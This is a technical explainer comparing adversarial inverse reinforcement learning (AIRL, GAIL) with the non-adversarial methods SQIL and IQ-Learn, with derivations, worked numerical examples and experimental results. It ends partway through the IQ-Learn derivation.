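# Inverse reinforcement learning without an adversary: SQIL, IQ-Learn and f-IRL as alternatives to AIRL

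## What is inverse reinforcement learning, and why does AIRL train an adversary?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function that would explain demonstrated behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a high reward. IRL suits tasks that are easier to demonstrate than to score, such as driving a car. If the environment changes, one can also train a new policy on the recovered reward, which is not possible with copied behaviour alone.

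*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) introduced adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which alternates between training a reward model and a policy with opposed objectives. Practitioners often find this adversarial training hard to get working. Three later methods, SQIL, IQ-Learn and f-IRL, were designed to avoid it.

### Demonstrations and compounding errors

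The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each step an agent is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r(s,a), and moves to a next state s' with probability P(s'|s,a). A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. In IRL the reward is unknown, and the learner has only trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions recorded from an expert. The expert may be a person or a trained program.

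Imitation learning uses such data to learn a policy that behaves like the demonstrator. Its simplest form is behavioural cloning, which uses supervised learning to predict the expert's actions from the expert's states. The clone's errors compound, because one slightly wrong action leads to a state that the expert never visited, where the clone has no data and is more likely to err again. If the clone has a 1% chance of leaving familiar states at each step, about 63% of runs will have left them within 100 steps.

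How much this matters depends on the task. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) found that cloning never got above 60% of expert performance on a simulated walking humanoid, while their method, GAIL, matched the expert at every dataset size they tried. On a simple arm-reaching task, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL.

The occupancy measure makes the difference precise. It is the discounted frequency with which a policy visits each state-action pair:

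ρ_π(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a)

Policies and valid occupancy measures correspond one to one, so matching the expert's occupancy measure ρ_E amounts to matching the expert's policy. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu point out in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) that cloning fits the expert's choice of action in states the expert visited, but its objective doesn't account for which states the learner will reach. GAIL and AIRL also match the state marginal, which is how often a policy visits each state. In experiments designed to separate the possible causes, Ghasemipour and colleagues traced most of the adversarial methods' advantage over cloning to matching the state marginal.

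### The maximum entropy model of the expert

To infer a reward from behaviour one needs an assumption about how rewards produce behaviour. "The expert always takes the best action" is a poor one, because real demonstrators vary and a single odd choice would contradict it. The standard assumption is a maximum entropy policy, one that maximises reward plus randomness (entropy). Two functions describe it. The soft Q-function Q(s,a) is the expected future reward plus entropy after taking a in s, and the soft value V(s) summarises a state:

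Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s')]

V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s,a)

The first line is the soft Bellman equation. The resulting policy chooses actions with probability π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)), which is proportional to exp(Q).

If a state has two actions with Q-values 1 and 0, then V = log(e + 1) ≈ 1.31, and the expert chooses them with probabilities exp(1 − 1.31) ≈ 0.73 and exp(0 − 1.31) ≈ 0.27. The expert usually takes the better action. Adding 5 to both Q-values leaves these probabilities unchanged. The expert's behaviour therefore shows how Q-values compare within a state but not their overall level, which makes it harder to recover the reward.

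Economists arrived at the same model separately. In their version, a person always picks the best option, but random shocks the observer cannot see change each option's value. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two versions predict the same data if the shocks are suitably scaled.

### The objective, and why solving it directly is slow

Maximum entropy IRL looks for a reward under which the expert does better than any other policy. In the form that Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) use in *IQ-Learn*, the problem is

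max over r, min over π:  E_ρE[r(s,a)] − E_ρπ[r(s,a)] − H(π) − ψ(r)

The first term is the expert's return, averaged over the demonstrations, the second is the learner's return, and H(π) is the learner's entropy. For any fixed reward, the inner minimisation over π is ordinary maximum entropy reinforcement learning, in which the learner maximises reward and entropy together. The outer maximisation raises the reward where the expert goes and lowers it where the learner goes.

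The last term, ψ, penalises some rewards more than others and is there because demonstrations are finite. Ho and Ermon show that with a constant penalty, the solution matches the expert's occupancy measure exactly. With only a few recorded trajectories in a large environment, the learner would then have to avoid every state-action pair missing from the recordings.

A direct solution has two nested loops. The outer loop adjusts the reward slightly, and the inner loop then runs reinforcement learning to completion, because the next adjustment depends on the best policy for the new reward. In a small problem with known dynamics, the inner loop can be soft value iteration, which applies the soft Bellman equation repeatedly and shrinks the error by a factor of γ each time. At γ = 0.99, cutting the error a hundredfold takes about 460 sweeps through all states and actions for each reward update.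 A grid with ten points along each of d dimensions has 10^d states. If the dynamics are unknown, the inner loop is a full training run in a simulator or on a robot.

### How GAIL shortens the loop

Ho and Ermon asked why one should solve for the reward at all if the aim is to imitate. When any function may serve as the reward, the max and the min can change places, and the objective becomes a problem about the policy alone:

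min over π:  d_ψ(ρ_π, ρ_E) − H(π)

Here d_ψ is a measure of difference between the two occupancy measures, and the choice of penalty ψ fixes which measure it is. Many useful choices belong to the family of f-divergences. An f-divergence compares two distributions through their ratio:

D_f(ρ_E ‖ ρ_π) = E_ρπ[ f(ρ_E / ρ_π) ]

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0, so that the divergence is zero when the distributions agree. Setting f(u) = u log u gives the forward Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, f(u) = −log u the reverse KL, and f(u) = (u − 1)² the χ² divergence. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, also in the family, compares each distribution with their average.

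The choice between forward and reverse KL changes the penalty for failing to match the expert. Suppose the expert splits its time equally between two places and the learner spends 99% of its time in one of them. The forward KL is about 1.61 and grows without limit as the learner's time in the second place approaches zero. The reverse KL is about 0.64 and never exceeds log 2 ≈ 0.69. Minimising the forward KL therefore pushes a learner to cover everything the expert does, while minimising the reverse KL allows it to cover only part.

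GAIL minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures. In a large environment we don't have formulas for these measures, so we can't compute the divergence directly, but we can estimate it from samples with a classifier. This classifier is the discriminator D(s,a), trained to output the probability that a pair came from the expert. (Ho and Ermon use the opposite labels; this report follows the later, more common convention.) The best possible discriminator is D = ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_π), and its log-odds, log D − log(1 − D), equal the log of the density ratio ρ_E / ρ_π.

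In each iteration, GAIL runs the current policy, takes one gradient step on the discriminator, and takes one reinforcement learning step on the policy with −log(1 − D) as its reward. This saves computation because each reward update needs only one policy step instead of a whole training run. However, GAIL doesn't recover a usable reward function. If it succeeds, expert and learner become indistinguishable, so D equals 0.5 everywhere and every action gets the same reward.

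### How AIRL keeps a reward

Fu and colleagues kept GAIL's alternation and changed the form of the discriminator:

D(s,a) = exp(f(s,a)) / (exp(f(s,a)) + π(a|s))

This f is a learned function, unrelated to the f of f-divergences. The policy's own action probability goes into the formula as a known number, so f is the only thing the classifier has to learn. AIRL uses the log-odds as the policy's reward, and they simplify:

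log D − log(1 − D) = f(s,a) − log π(a|s)

The −log π terms, summed over a trajectory and averaged, are the policy's entropy, so the policy step is maximum entropy reinforcement learning with f as the reward. This is the same as the inner problem of the IRL objective.

In the two-action example, treated as a one-step task, the expert chooses with probabilities 0.73 and 0.27 and the learner still chooses evenly. The best discriminator has f equal to the log of the expert's probabilities, −0.31 and −1.31. The learner's rewards are −0.31 − log 0.5 ≈ 0.38 for the first action and −1.31 − log 0.5 ≈ −0.62 for the second, so it shifts towards the first. Once it reaches 0.73 and 0.27, both rewards are zero and D is 0.5, as in GAIL, but f still differs between the actions, at −0.31 and −1.31.

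Those two numbers are Q − V, the advantage of each action over the value of its state. The advantage is a valid reward because maximising it reproduces the expert, but it mixes what the expert wants with how this particular environment works. This is an example of reward shaping, which adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward, where Φ can be any function of the state. Over a trajectory the added terms cancel in pairs, leaving only −Φ of the starting state. No action can change that, so the optimal policy stays the same, and demonstrations from one environment cannot distinguish the original reward from the shaped one. But if the environment changes, actions lead to different next states, and a shaping term included in a reward on states and actions may start to favour the wrong actions.

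AIRL's answer is to give shaping a place of its own. It splits f into two networks:

f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

where g is a reward that depends on the state alone and h takes up the shaping. The hope is that h can be thrown away after training and g kept. Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward up to a constant, under conditions that include deterministic dynamics and a true reward that depends only on the state.

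Each round of the finished algorithm has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and collect trajectories.
2. Train the discriminator, and with it g and h, to tell expert transitions from the policy's.
3. Compute the reward log D − log(1 − D).
4. Improve the policy on that reward with any reinforcement learning method.

In an earlier adversarial method, the discriminator classified whole trajectories. When Fu and colleagues tried this, the discriminator overfitted and gave the policy a poor learning signal, so AIRL's discriminator classifies single transitions instead.

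### Why alternating updates can fail

The IRL objective is convex in the learner's occupancy measure and concave in the reward, and Garg and colleagues note that it has a single solution when the penalty is strongly convex. But these properties no longer hold for the neural network weights that AIRL adjusts. AIRL also updates the learner and the reward only a little at a time.

Small alternating gradient steps can fail to reach the solution even in a very simple game. Suppose one player chooses x to minimize xy and the other chooses y to maximize it. The solution is x = y = 0, but if the players take small gradient steps in turn, the point (x, y) circles the solution and never reaches it. Entropy and reward penalties damp this circling by an amount that depends on the step sizes.

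In AIRL, the circling shows up as a reward that keeps changing. Each discriminator update changes what the policy should do, and each policy update changes the discriminator's training data. Fu and colleagues' proof that the discriminator step follows the true IRL gradient assumes that the policy is already optimal for the current f, but a single improvement step usually doesn't make it optimal. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) saw the effect in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* when they started training from a behavioural clone. The clone was much better than a random policy, but it usually got worse quickly because the first updates came from a discriminator and a value network with random weights.

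The quality of the signal is a separate difficulty. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) divide the reward into two stages. The discriminator estimates the log density ratio ℓ = log(ρ_E / ρ_π), and a formula then turns ℓ into a reward. Each formula corresponds to an f-divergence. The table shows three of them, with the reward each gives when the learner visits a state-action pair about twenty times as often as the expert (ℓ = −3), equally often (ℓ = 0), and about a twentieth as often (ℓ = 3). FAIRL is a forward-KL variant of AIRL that Ghasemipour and colleagues proposed.

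| Method | Divergence | Reward | ℓ = −3 | ℓ = 0 | ℓ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL | Reverse KL | ℓ | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| GAIL | Jensen-Shannon | log(1 + exp ℓ) | 0.05 | 0.69 | 3.05 |
| FAIRL | Forward KL | −ℓ exp ℓ | 0.15 | 0 | −60.3 |

(The label for AIRL follows Ghasemipour and colleagues. Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, dispute that AIRL minimises the reverse KL between state marginals.)

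If the discriminator separates the two data sets too easily, ℓ is very negative for every learner sample. GAIL's reward is then close to zero for all of them, and the policy cannot learn to prefer a slightly better action to a worse one. The discriminator can also score poor transitions too highly. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, describes discriminators that give such transitions scores near one early in training. The reward −log(1 − D) rises steeply as D approaches one, and the resulting spikes destabilise the policy. Clipping the reward is one remedy.

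Training the discriminator less does not always help. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which applies adversarial IRL to reasoning in language models, reports that one discriminator update per policy step leaves the discriminator under-trained and the reward noisy, so it adds more updates. Orsini and colleagues, working on simulated robots, found that the best learning rate for the discriminator could be 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's. Practitioners have to find the right balance by trial and error on each problem.

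That search takes a lot of compute. Orsini and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents to compare over 50 design choices and found that the choices interact, so tuning one with the others fixed can give misleading results. The choice of input normalisation often mattered more than the choice of reward formula or reinforcement learning algorithm. AIRL's reward formula did best on demonstrations from trained programs and GAIL's on demonstrations from people. Some of GAIL's apparent success came from its reward always being positive. In tasks where an episode ends when the robot falls, this rewards the policy for staying upright, whether or not it imitates the demonstrations. GAIL's large lead on such tasks vanished once the researchers added an absorbing state, which an episode enters when it ends and never leaves, so that the time after an ending also carries a learned reward. The log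 π term in AIRL's discriminator, which lets f remain usable as a reward, significantly hurt performance.

Researchers have responded to these findings in different ways. In *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021) automatically tuned a range of algorithms under one set-up and mainly recommended considering non-adversarial methods. Chirra and colleagues kept the adversary but had a language model propose and refine reward formulas. Training was more stable with the formula it found than with the human-designed ones in the table. If a better formula can fix much of the instability, adversarial training itself may cause less of it than is usually thought.

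Stable training does not guarantee a good result either. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark built on a game with a peg and a ball, includes a GAIL run with several stabilising measures. The discriminator's loss settled near 0.68, almost the same as the 0.69 of a classifier that cannot distinguish expert from learner, and its accuracy was 55 to 60%. The policy played badly, even though by those measures it had nearly matched the expert. The discriminator's outputs varied too little to give the policy much to learn from.

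SQIL, IQ-Learn and f-IRL therefore face two separate questions. Does removing the adversary make training stable? And does a usable reward survive the removal?

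## How does SQIL imitate an expert with rewards fixed at one and zero?

SQIL (soft Q imitation learning) replaces AIRL's learned reward with two constants. *SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) gives the agent a reward of 1 for every transition in the demonstrations and 0 for every transition it collects itself, then trains it with ordinary reinforcement learning. Because these rewards never change, there is no discriminator to train.

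The method builds on soft Q-learning, an existing algorithm that fits the soft Q-function to stored transitions (s, a, s'). The store is called a replay buffer. SQIL uses it as follows:

1. Put the demonstrations in the buffer with reward 1, and keep them there for the whole run.
2. Let the agent act with probabilities proportional to exp Q(s,a), and store each new transition with reward 0.
3. Draw a batch that is half demonstrations and half new experience.
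4. Take a gradient step that reduces the squared soft Bellman error on this batch, then go back to step 2.

The soft Bellman error is the gap between the two sides of the soft Bellman equation. For a dataset B in which every transition has reward r, its average square is

δ²(B, r) = average over B of [Q(s,a) − (r + γV(s'))]²

and SQIL minimises

δ²(demonstrations, 1) + λ δ²(new experience, 0)

where the weight λ is 1 by default. With continuous actions one can't sum over all actions to get V(s'), so Reddy and colleagues use soft actor-critic, an actor-critic method, with the same labels and the same half-and-half batches. Either version takes only a few changes to existing code. Researchers still build on it: *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) extends this kind of training to cases where hidden factors influenced the expert's choices.

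### Why the agent returns to demonstrated states

An agent trained by behavioural cloning doesn't learn how to return to the demonstrated states after drifting away from them. A SQIL agent can learn this through the γV(s') term. Suppose an action takes the agent from an unfamiliar state to a demonstrated one. The transition earns a reward of 0, but the target for its Q-value is 0 + γV(s'), and V(s') is high because the demonstrations continue from there with a reward of 1 at every step.

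If we ignore entropy and assume that the agent's own experience doesn't yet overlap with the demonstrations, staying on the demonstrated path forever has a value of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 at γ = 0.99. A state one step away from the path has a value of 99, and a state ten steps away about 90. Actions that never lead back to the path have a value of 0, so the agent learns to prefer the ones that do.

Every batch contains demonstrations, so the agent can learn that a demonstrated state is valuable without reaching it. This works because soft Q-learning is off-policy, meaning it can learn from transitions that another policy produced. Learning from demonstrated states in this way matters most when states are images or continuous measurements, since the agent may never see exactly the same state as the expert. The Q-network then has to generalize high values from demonstrated states to similar ones.

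The incentive to move towards the demonstrations weakens with distance. In the same example, a state 200 steps away is worth about 13, and one 500 steps away less than 1. *Discriminator Soft Actor Critic without Extrinsic Rewards* (2020) objects that a SQIL agent that starts far from the demonstrations receives almost nothing but zero rewards until it happens to get near them. It proposes bringing back a learned reward, which can give credit for roughly expert-like behaviour in states that nobody demonstrated.

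### The reward the agent effectively receives

The rewards are fixed, but the same state-action pair can appear with a reward of 1 and a reward of 0. As the agent gets better at imitating, more of its own transitions look like the expert's, but they still go into the buffer with a reward of 0.

To see what the Q-function learns from such conflicting labels, take a single pair (s,a) and hold the future term γV fixed. With λ = 1, the pair contributes this much to the loss:

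ρ_E (Q − 1 − γV)² + ρ_π (Q − γV)²

Here ρ_E is the pair's frequency in the demonstrations and ρ_π its frequency in the agent's stored experience, including experience from earlier versions of the policy. Setting the derivative with respect to Q to zero gives

Q = γV + ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_π)

Minimizing squared error averages the labels, so the agent learns as if a state-action pair had a reward of ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_π), where ρ_E and ρ_π are the pair's shares of the expert's and the agent's data. If the pair makes up 0.02 of the expert's data and 0.06 of the agent's, the effective reward is 0.02/0.08 = 0.25. If the agent imitates perfectly, the effective reward is 0.5 for every pair the expert visits. A pair that appears only in the agent's experience gets 0.

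This formula is also the output D of the best possible discriminator in GAIL. *Value from Observations* (Bloesch, Wulfmeier and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about a variant of SQIL for demonstrations without recorded actions. The binary labels recover a perfect discriminator's output, and the learned value is the discounted sum of the probabilities that future states came from the expert.

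SQIL's effective reward is therefore D itself. It is 0.05 for a pair the learner visits about twenty times as often as the expert, 0.50 for a pair they visit equally often, and 0.95 for a pair the learner visits about a twentieth as often. Because the effective reward always stays between 0 and 1, SQIL avoids the spikes in GAIL's reward.

The drawback is that the reward for copying the expert decays from 1 to 0.5 as the agent improves. Drawing half of each batch from the demonstrations keeps it from decaying further. If SQIL instead sampled uniformly from a buffer with 1,000 demonstrated transitions and 99,000 new ones, the reward for perfect imitation would be only 0.01. For a general weight λ, Reddy and colleagues give 1/(1 + λ) as the minimum effective reward. This floor applies only to pairs that the agent visits no more often than the expert does. The pair in the example above gets 0.25,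 which is below the floor of 0.5.

Reddy and colleagues advise stopping once the squared soft Bellman error has settled at a minimum, and they found that the reward decay did no harm when they did this. *Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting* (2020) reports that SQIL, GAIL and AIRL all had occasional drops in performance when each method's best configuration was retrained for twice as long as in the original search. The drops were particularly severe with continuous actions, and the paper links SQIL's to the decaying reward. It also argues that early stopping is hard to apply in practice, because without a true reward one can't see when performance starts to fall. Reddy and colleagues' rule avoids this problem by monitoring the loss instead. However, a low Bellman error only shows that the Q-function is consistent with the labels, and the policy may still be poor.

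### The link to regularised behavioural cloning

The averaging argument explains how to interpret SQIL's reward labels, but Reddy and colleagues arrived at them by adding a penalty to behavioural cloning.

If the policy is proportional to exp(Q), cloning minimises the sum of V(s) − Q(s,a) over the demonstrations. This raises the Q-values of demonstrated actions above those of other actions in the same state, but does not constrain Q in states the expert never visited.

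Any Q-function implies a reward, which one gets by solving the soft Bellman equation for r:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')]

Regularised behavioural cloning adds a penalty on the size of this implied reward. Because the reward depends on the next state, the penalty brings the environment's dynamics into the objective. Reddy and colleagues took the idea from Bilal Piot and colleagues, who penalised absolute values summed over every state and action. That sum can't be computed in a continuous environment, so Reddy and colleagues penalise squares, only at transitions sampled from the demonstrations and the agent's own runs. They call the penalty a sparsity prior, a preference for rewards that are zero almost everywhere. The name fits the absolute values better, since squared penalties shrink rewards but don't usually make them exactly zero.

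The step from here to SQIL is a matter of completing the square. Write x for Q(s,a) − γV(s') at a demonstrated transition, and let c be the weight of the penalty there. The loss for that transition is

V(s) − Q(s,a) + c x²

Since Q(s,a) = x + γV(s'), this equals

V(s) − γV(s') + c (x − 1/(2c))² − 1/(4c)

The squared term is the soft Bellman error with a reward of 1/(2c), which equals SQIL's reward of 1 when c = 1/2. The last term is a constant, so it doesn't affect training. Transitions from the agent's own runs have no cloning term, so their penalty is the soft Bellman error with a reward of 0, as in SQIL.

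That leaves V(s) − γV(s') at each demonstrated step. If γ = 1, these terms cancel along a trajectory, because the value subtracted at one step is added at the next:

[V(s₀) − V(s₁)] + [V(s₁) − V(s₂)] + … + [V(s_{T−1}) − V(s_T)] = V(s₀) − V(s_T)

The final state s_T is absorbing and has a value of zero, so only V(s₀) is left. Up to constant weights, regularised cloning therefore minimises SQIL's loss plus the soft value of the starting state. If γ is below 1, a small multiple of every later state's value also remains.

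SQIL drops the V(s₀) term, so it is closely related to regularised cloning but not identical to it. The term matters in practice, since regularised cloning did clearly worse than SQIL in one of the tests below. The derivation therefore can't fully explain why SQIL works.

### What the experiments found

Reddy and colleagues tested whether SQIL can recover from unfamiliar states by changing where the agent starts. In Car Racing, a driving game with image input, they gave each method 20 demonstrations and then turned the car 90 degrees at the start, which never happened in the demonstrations. SQIL scored 375 on average, against 480 for the expert, −45 for behavioural cloning and −97 for GAIL. SQIL's car made a tight turn through the grass and got back on the road, while the behavioural cloning car tended to drive straight ahead off the track.

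With the usual start, SQIL scored 704 and cloning 698, so the gap between them with the shifted start comes from the shift. The comparison with GAIL is less informative, because GAIL scored −66 even with the usual start. Reddy and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training a discriminator on images. On two simulated robots with simpler inputs, SQIL and GAIL performed about equally well.

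The 2019 experiments used Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, to examine which parts of SQIL matter. The table gives the success rates. In the shifted condition, the craft started in a position that never occurred in the demonstrations.

| Method | Shifted start | Usual start |
|---|---|---|
| SQIL | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| SQIL without new samples (λ = 0) | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| SQIL with γ = 0 | 0.41 | 0.84 |
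| SQIL with new samples from a random policy | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| Regularised behavioural cloning | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| Behavioural cloning | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| GAIL, with learned rewards at episode ends | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| GAIL, original version | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Expert | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Each change to SQIL made much more difference with the shifted start than with the usual one. Without new samples, the Q-function has no data about unfamiliar states. With γ = 0, its values don't depend on what happens after an action, so high values can't spread back from the demonstrated states. Samples from a random policy help less than the agent's own, presumably because they cover states that the agent rarely reaches.

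The original version of GAIL beat SQIL from the shifted start. GAIL's reward in this test was always negative, which happens to favour ending the episode quickly, and landing ends the episode.

We can learn little about the decaying reward from these results. Reddy and colleagues set λ to 0.01 for Car Racing and to one millionth for Lunar Lander, so by their formula the effective reward for perfect imitation falls only to 0.99 and 0.999999. The Lunar Lander figures also come from each method's best run of 100 consecutive episodes during training, so they wouldn't show a later drop. Even a tiny weight on the agent's own experience made a large difference, since a λ of zero gave 0.12 and a λ of one millionth gave 0.89.

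SQIL did less well in later tests. Garg and colleagues found that it wasn't competitive when it learned from recorded data alone, or from a single demonstration on simulated robots. Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025), in *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*, trained six methods on images of small mazes and tested them on mazes with different walls. SQIL reached the goal in 4% of the training mazes, 1% of the validation mazes and none of the test mazes, the lowest of the six each time. Behavioural cloning reached it in 37%, 6% and 2%.

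A new maze is a harder test than a new starting position, and no method got above 5% on the test mazes. SQIL's 4% on the training mazes suggests that it failed to learn the task, so its test result isn't clear evidence about generalisation. The image network may have been part of the problem. With a stronger network and ten times as much training, cloning solved 53% of the test mazes, but Gavenski and Rodrigues didn't repeat this with SQIL. Still, the recovery that Reddy and colleagues saw in Car Racing doesn't extend to every kind of unfamiliar state.

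### Does SQIL settle on the expert's behaviour?

Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't proved that SQIL matches the expert's occupancy measure, even with unlimited demonstrations. Garg and colleagues argue that SQIL has no unique point to converge to. In their analysis, a well-behaved reward is a function of the density ratio between expert and learner. SQIL instead rewards a state-action pair with 1 or 0 depending on which half of the batch it came from, so the solution shifts with the sampling, and training can become unstable near convergence.

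The averaging argument partly addresses this. For fixed data and a fixed future term, the squared error has a single minimum, where the effective reward, ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_π), is a function of the density ratio. Random batches add noise around this minimum, as they do in most machine learning, but don't remove it. *LS-IQ* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2023) derives a very similar loss with fixed labels from a penalised form of the IRL objective, although SQIL's choice of 1 and 0 doesn't fit that derivation.

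Garg and colleagues make a stronger case about instability. The labels are noisiest when the agent imitates perfectly, because each label for a given state-action pair is then equally likely to be 1 or 0. A neural network also may not average the labels accurately. In a continuous environment the same pair almost never occurs twice, so the averaging depends on the network treating nearby pairs alike.

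Even with averaging, training may also not settle at the expert's policy. Take a one-step task with two actions, which the expert chooses with probabilities 0.73 and 0.27. If the learner matched these probabilities, both actions would have an effective reward of 0.5, and therefore equal Q-values. A maximum entropy policy chooses evenly between actions with equal Q-values, so the learner would move away from the expert. It settles at about 0.55 and 0.45, where the effective rewards are 0.73/(0.73 + 0.55) ≈ 0.57 and 0.27/(0.27 + 0.45) ≈ 0.38. The resulting gap of about 0.2 between Q-values produces those probabilities.

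In this small example, the learner converges to a unique policy, but it doesn't match the expert's. The entropy bonus causes the error because it is large compared with rewards between 0 and 1. If the entropy weight is cut to a tenth of its value, the learner chooses the first action with probability 0.67, and this probability approaches the expert's 0.73 as the weight approaches zero. In longer tasks, leaving the demonstrated path also reduces future reward, which can widen the gap between good and bad actions.

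### AdRIL and other successors

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, describe SQIL as a degenerate case of their own method, AdRIL, in which the discriminator is never updated. In their view, this is why SQIL lacks performance guarantees and needs early stopping.

AdRIL works in rounds. In round k, demonstrated transitions have a reward of 1, transitions from earlier runs have a reward proportional to −1/k, and all others have a reward of 0. The negative reward shrinks as the pool of earlier runs grows, so that its total stays in balance with the total for the demonstrations. The effective reward for a pair is proportional to ρ_E − ρ_π, with ρ_π averaged over all the earlier runs. For the pair with frequencies of 0.02 and 0.06, this difference is −0.04, whereas SQIL gives a reward of +0.25. Once the earlier runs match the expert on average, AdRIL's effective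 reward is zero.

On simulated robots, AdRIL outperformed GAIL in every environment, and its performance didn't collapse as SQIL's did. The drawback is that AdRIL's reward changes between rounds, but AdRIL computes it with a formula and doesn't train a second network.

Bloesch and colleagues kept the fixed labels and compared them with a learned discriminator. Their method learns from stored expert demonstrations, which don't include actions, and a stored background set of the agent's own attempts. On simulated manipulation tasks, the version with labels of 1 and 0 mostly improved on the behaviour in the background data, while the version with a discriminator didn't. The discriminator did better on a simulated walker, possibly because the fixed labels give the agent's own attempts no immediate reward. When the background data was a mixture of expert and random behaviour, both versions did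 worse than cloning that data.

SQIL does not learn a reward function for the task, because its rewards of one and zero are the same whatever the expert is trying to do. Reddy and colleagues list this as a second limitation. The implied reward Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')] can still be computed after training, but by the averaging argument it is roughly ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_π), which measures how typical a state-action pair is of the expert compared with the learner. As imitation improves, this value flattens towards 0.5 along the expert's path, as the output of GAIL's discriminator does. Reddy and colleagues suggested replacing the constants in the Bellman error with a reward model that has its own parameters, but left that to future work.

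## How does IQ-Learn get a reward and a policy from one Q-function?

SQIL learns a Q-function that implies a reward, but it trains that function on fixed labels unrelated to the task. IQ-Learn (inverse soft-Q learning), which Garg and colleagues introduced in 2021, instead searches for the Q-function whose implied reward solves the maximum entropy IRL problem. The same Q-function defines the policy, which chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q). When actions are discrete, it replaces both AIRL's reward model and its policy network.

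The starting point is the maximum entropy IRL objective:

max over r, min over π:  E_ρE[r(s,a)] − E_ρπ[r(s,a)] − H(π) − ψ(r)

The derivation replaces the reward with a Q-function, rewrites the learner's terms so that they can be estimated without samples from the learner, and then solves the minimisation over π in closed form.

### Swapping the reward for a Q-function

Take any Q-function and any policy π. The soft value of a state under that policy is the average Q-value plus the policy's entropy there:

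V^π(s) = E_{a∼π}[Q(s,a) − log π(a|s)]

If π is proportional to exp(Q), this equals log Σ_a exp Q(s,a), the V(s) of the soft Bellman equation. The inverse soft Bellman operator then gives the reward that Q implies under π:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V^π(s')]

For a fixed policy, Q-functions and rewards correspond one-to-one. The formula gives the reward for a known Q. The Q for a known reward is the solution to Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V^π(s')]. Applying the right-hand side repeatedly, as in soft value iteration, leads to the same Q from any starting guess. A search over Q-functions therefore covers every possible reward once.

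The use of Q-functions to represent rewards predates IQ-Learn. *RIZE* (2025), an imitation method, traces it to work by Piot and others in 2014. In *Bridging the Gap Between Imitation Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Piot, Geist and Pietquin used an "inverse optimal Bellman operator" to show a one-to-one correspondence between the solutions of imitation learning and those of IRL. Their operator takes the value of a state to be the value of its best action, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, while IQ-Learn uses the soft value. Geist later co-wrote *IQ-Learn*.

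### Removing the learner's samples

In the IRL objective, the learner contributes its expected reward and its entropy. If we write the reward in terms of Q, the two combine:

E_ρπ[r(s,a)] + H(π) = E_ρπ[Q(s,a) − log π(a|s) − γV^π(s')] = E_ρπ[V^π(s) − γV^π(s')]

The last expression telescopes. Along a trajectory, step t has weight γ^t, and the value subtracted at one step cancels the value added at the next:

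[V^π(s₀) − γV^π(s₁)] + γ[V^π(s₁) − γV^π(s₂)] + γ²[V^π(s₂) − γV^π(s₃)] + … = V^π(s₀)

The learner's terms add up to (1 − γ)E[V^π(s₀)], where s₀ is a starting state, because V^π(s₀) is by definition the reward and entropy that the learner can expect from s₀ on, and the occupancy measure includes a factor of 1 − γ. This expression can be estimated from starting states alone, and the demonstrations already contain some. Estimating the original expression would require running the current policy, as AIRL does in every round.

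Garg and colleagues also restrict the penalty ψ to a form that depends on the expert's data alone:

ψ(r) = E_ρE[r(s,a) − φ(r(s,a))]

Here φ is a concave function. Setting φ(x) = x means no penalty, and φ(x) = x − x²/4 penalises the squared reward. The objective becomes

J(π,Q) = E_ρE[φ(Q(s,a) − γE[V^π(s')])] − (1 − γ)E[V^π(s₀)]

### Solving for the policy with a formula

The objective still has a minimum over π inside a maximum over Q. However, π now appears only through V^π, and one can rewrite V^π as

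V^π(s) = V(s) − KL(π(·|s) ‖ exp(Q(s,·))/Z(s))

where Z(s) = Σ_a exp Q(s,a) makes the probabilities sum to one, and V(s) = log Z(s). The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if π equals exp(Q)/Z. For two actions with Q-values 1 and 0, the policy exp(Q)/Z has a soft value of 1.31. A policy that chooses evenly has a soft value of only 0.5 + log 2 ≈ 1.19, and the difference of 0.12 is the KL divergence between the two policies.

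If φ is non-decreasing, a larger V^π lowers both terms of J, so minimising J over π means maximising V^π. With Q fixed, V^π(s) depends only on the policy's action probabilities in state s, so the policy exp(Q)/Z maximises V^π in all states at once.

This shortcut works because the calculation holds Q fixed and lets the implied reward change with the policy. Classical IRL holds the reward fixed instead, so changing the policy changes the Q-values, and finding the best policy takes a full reinforcement learning run.

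Substituting exp(Q)/Z for π leaves a maximisation over Q alone:

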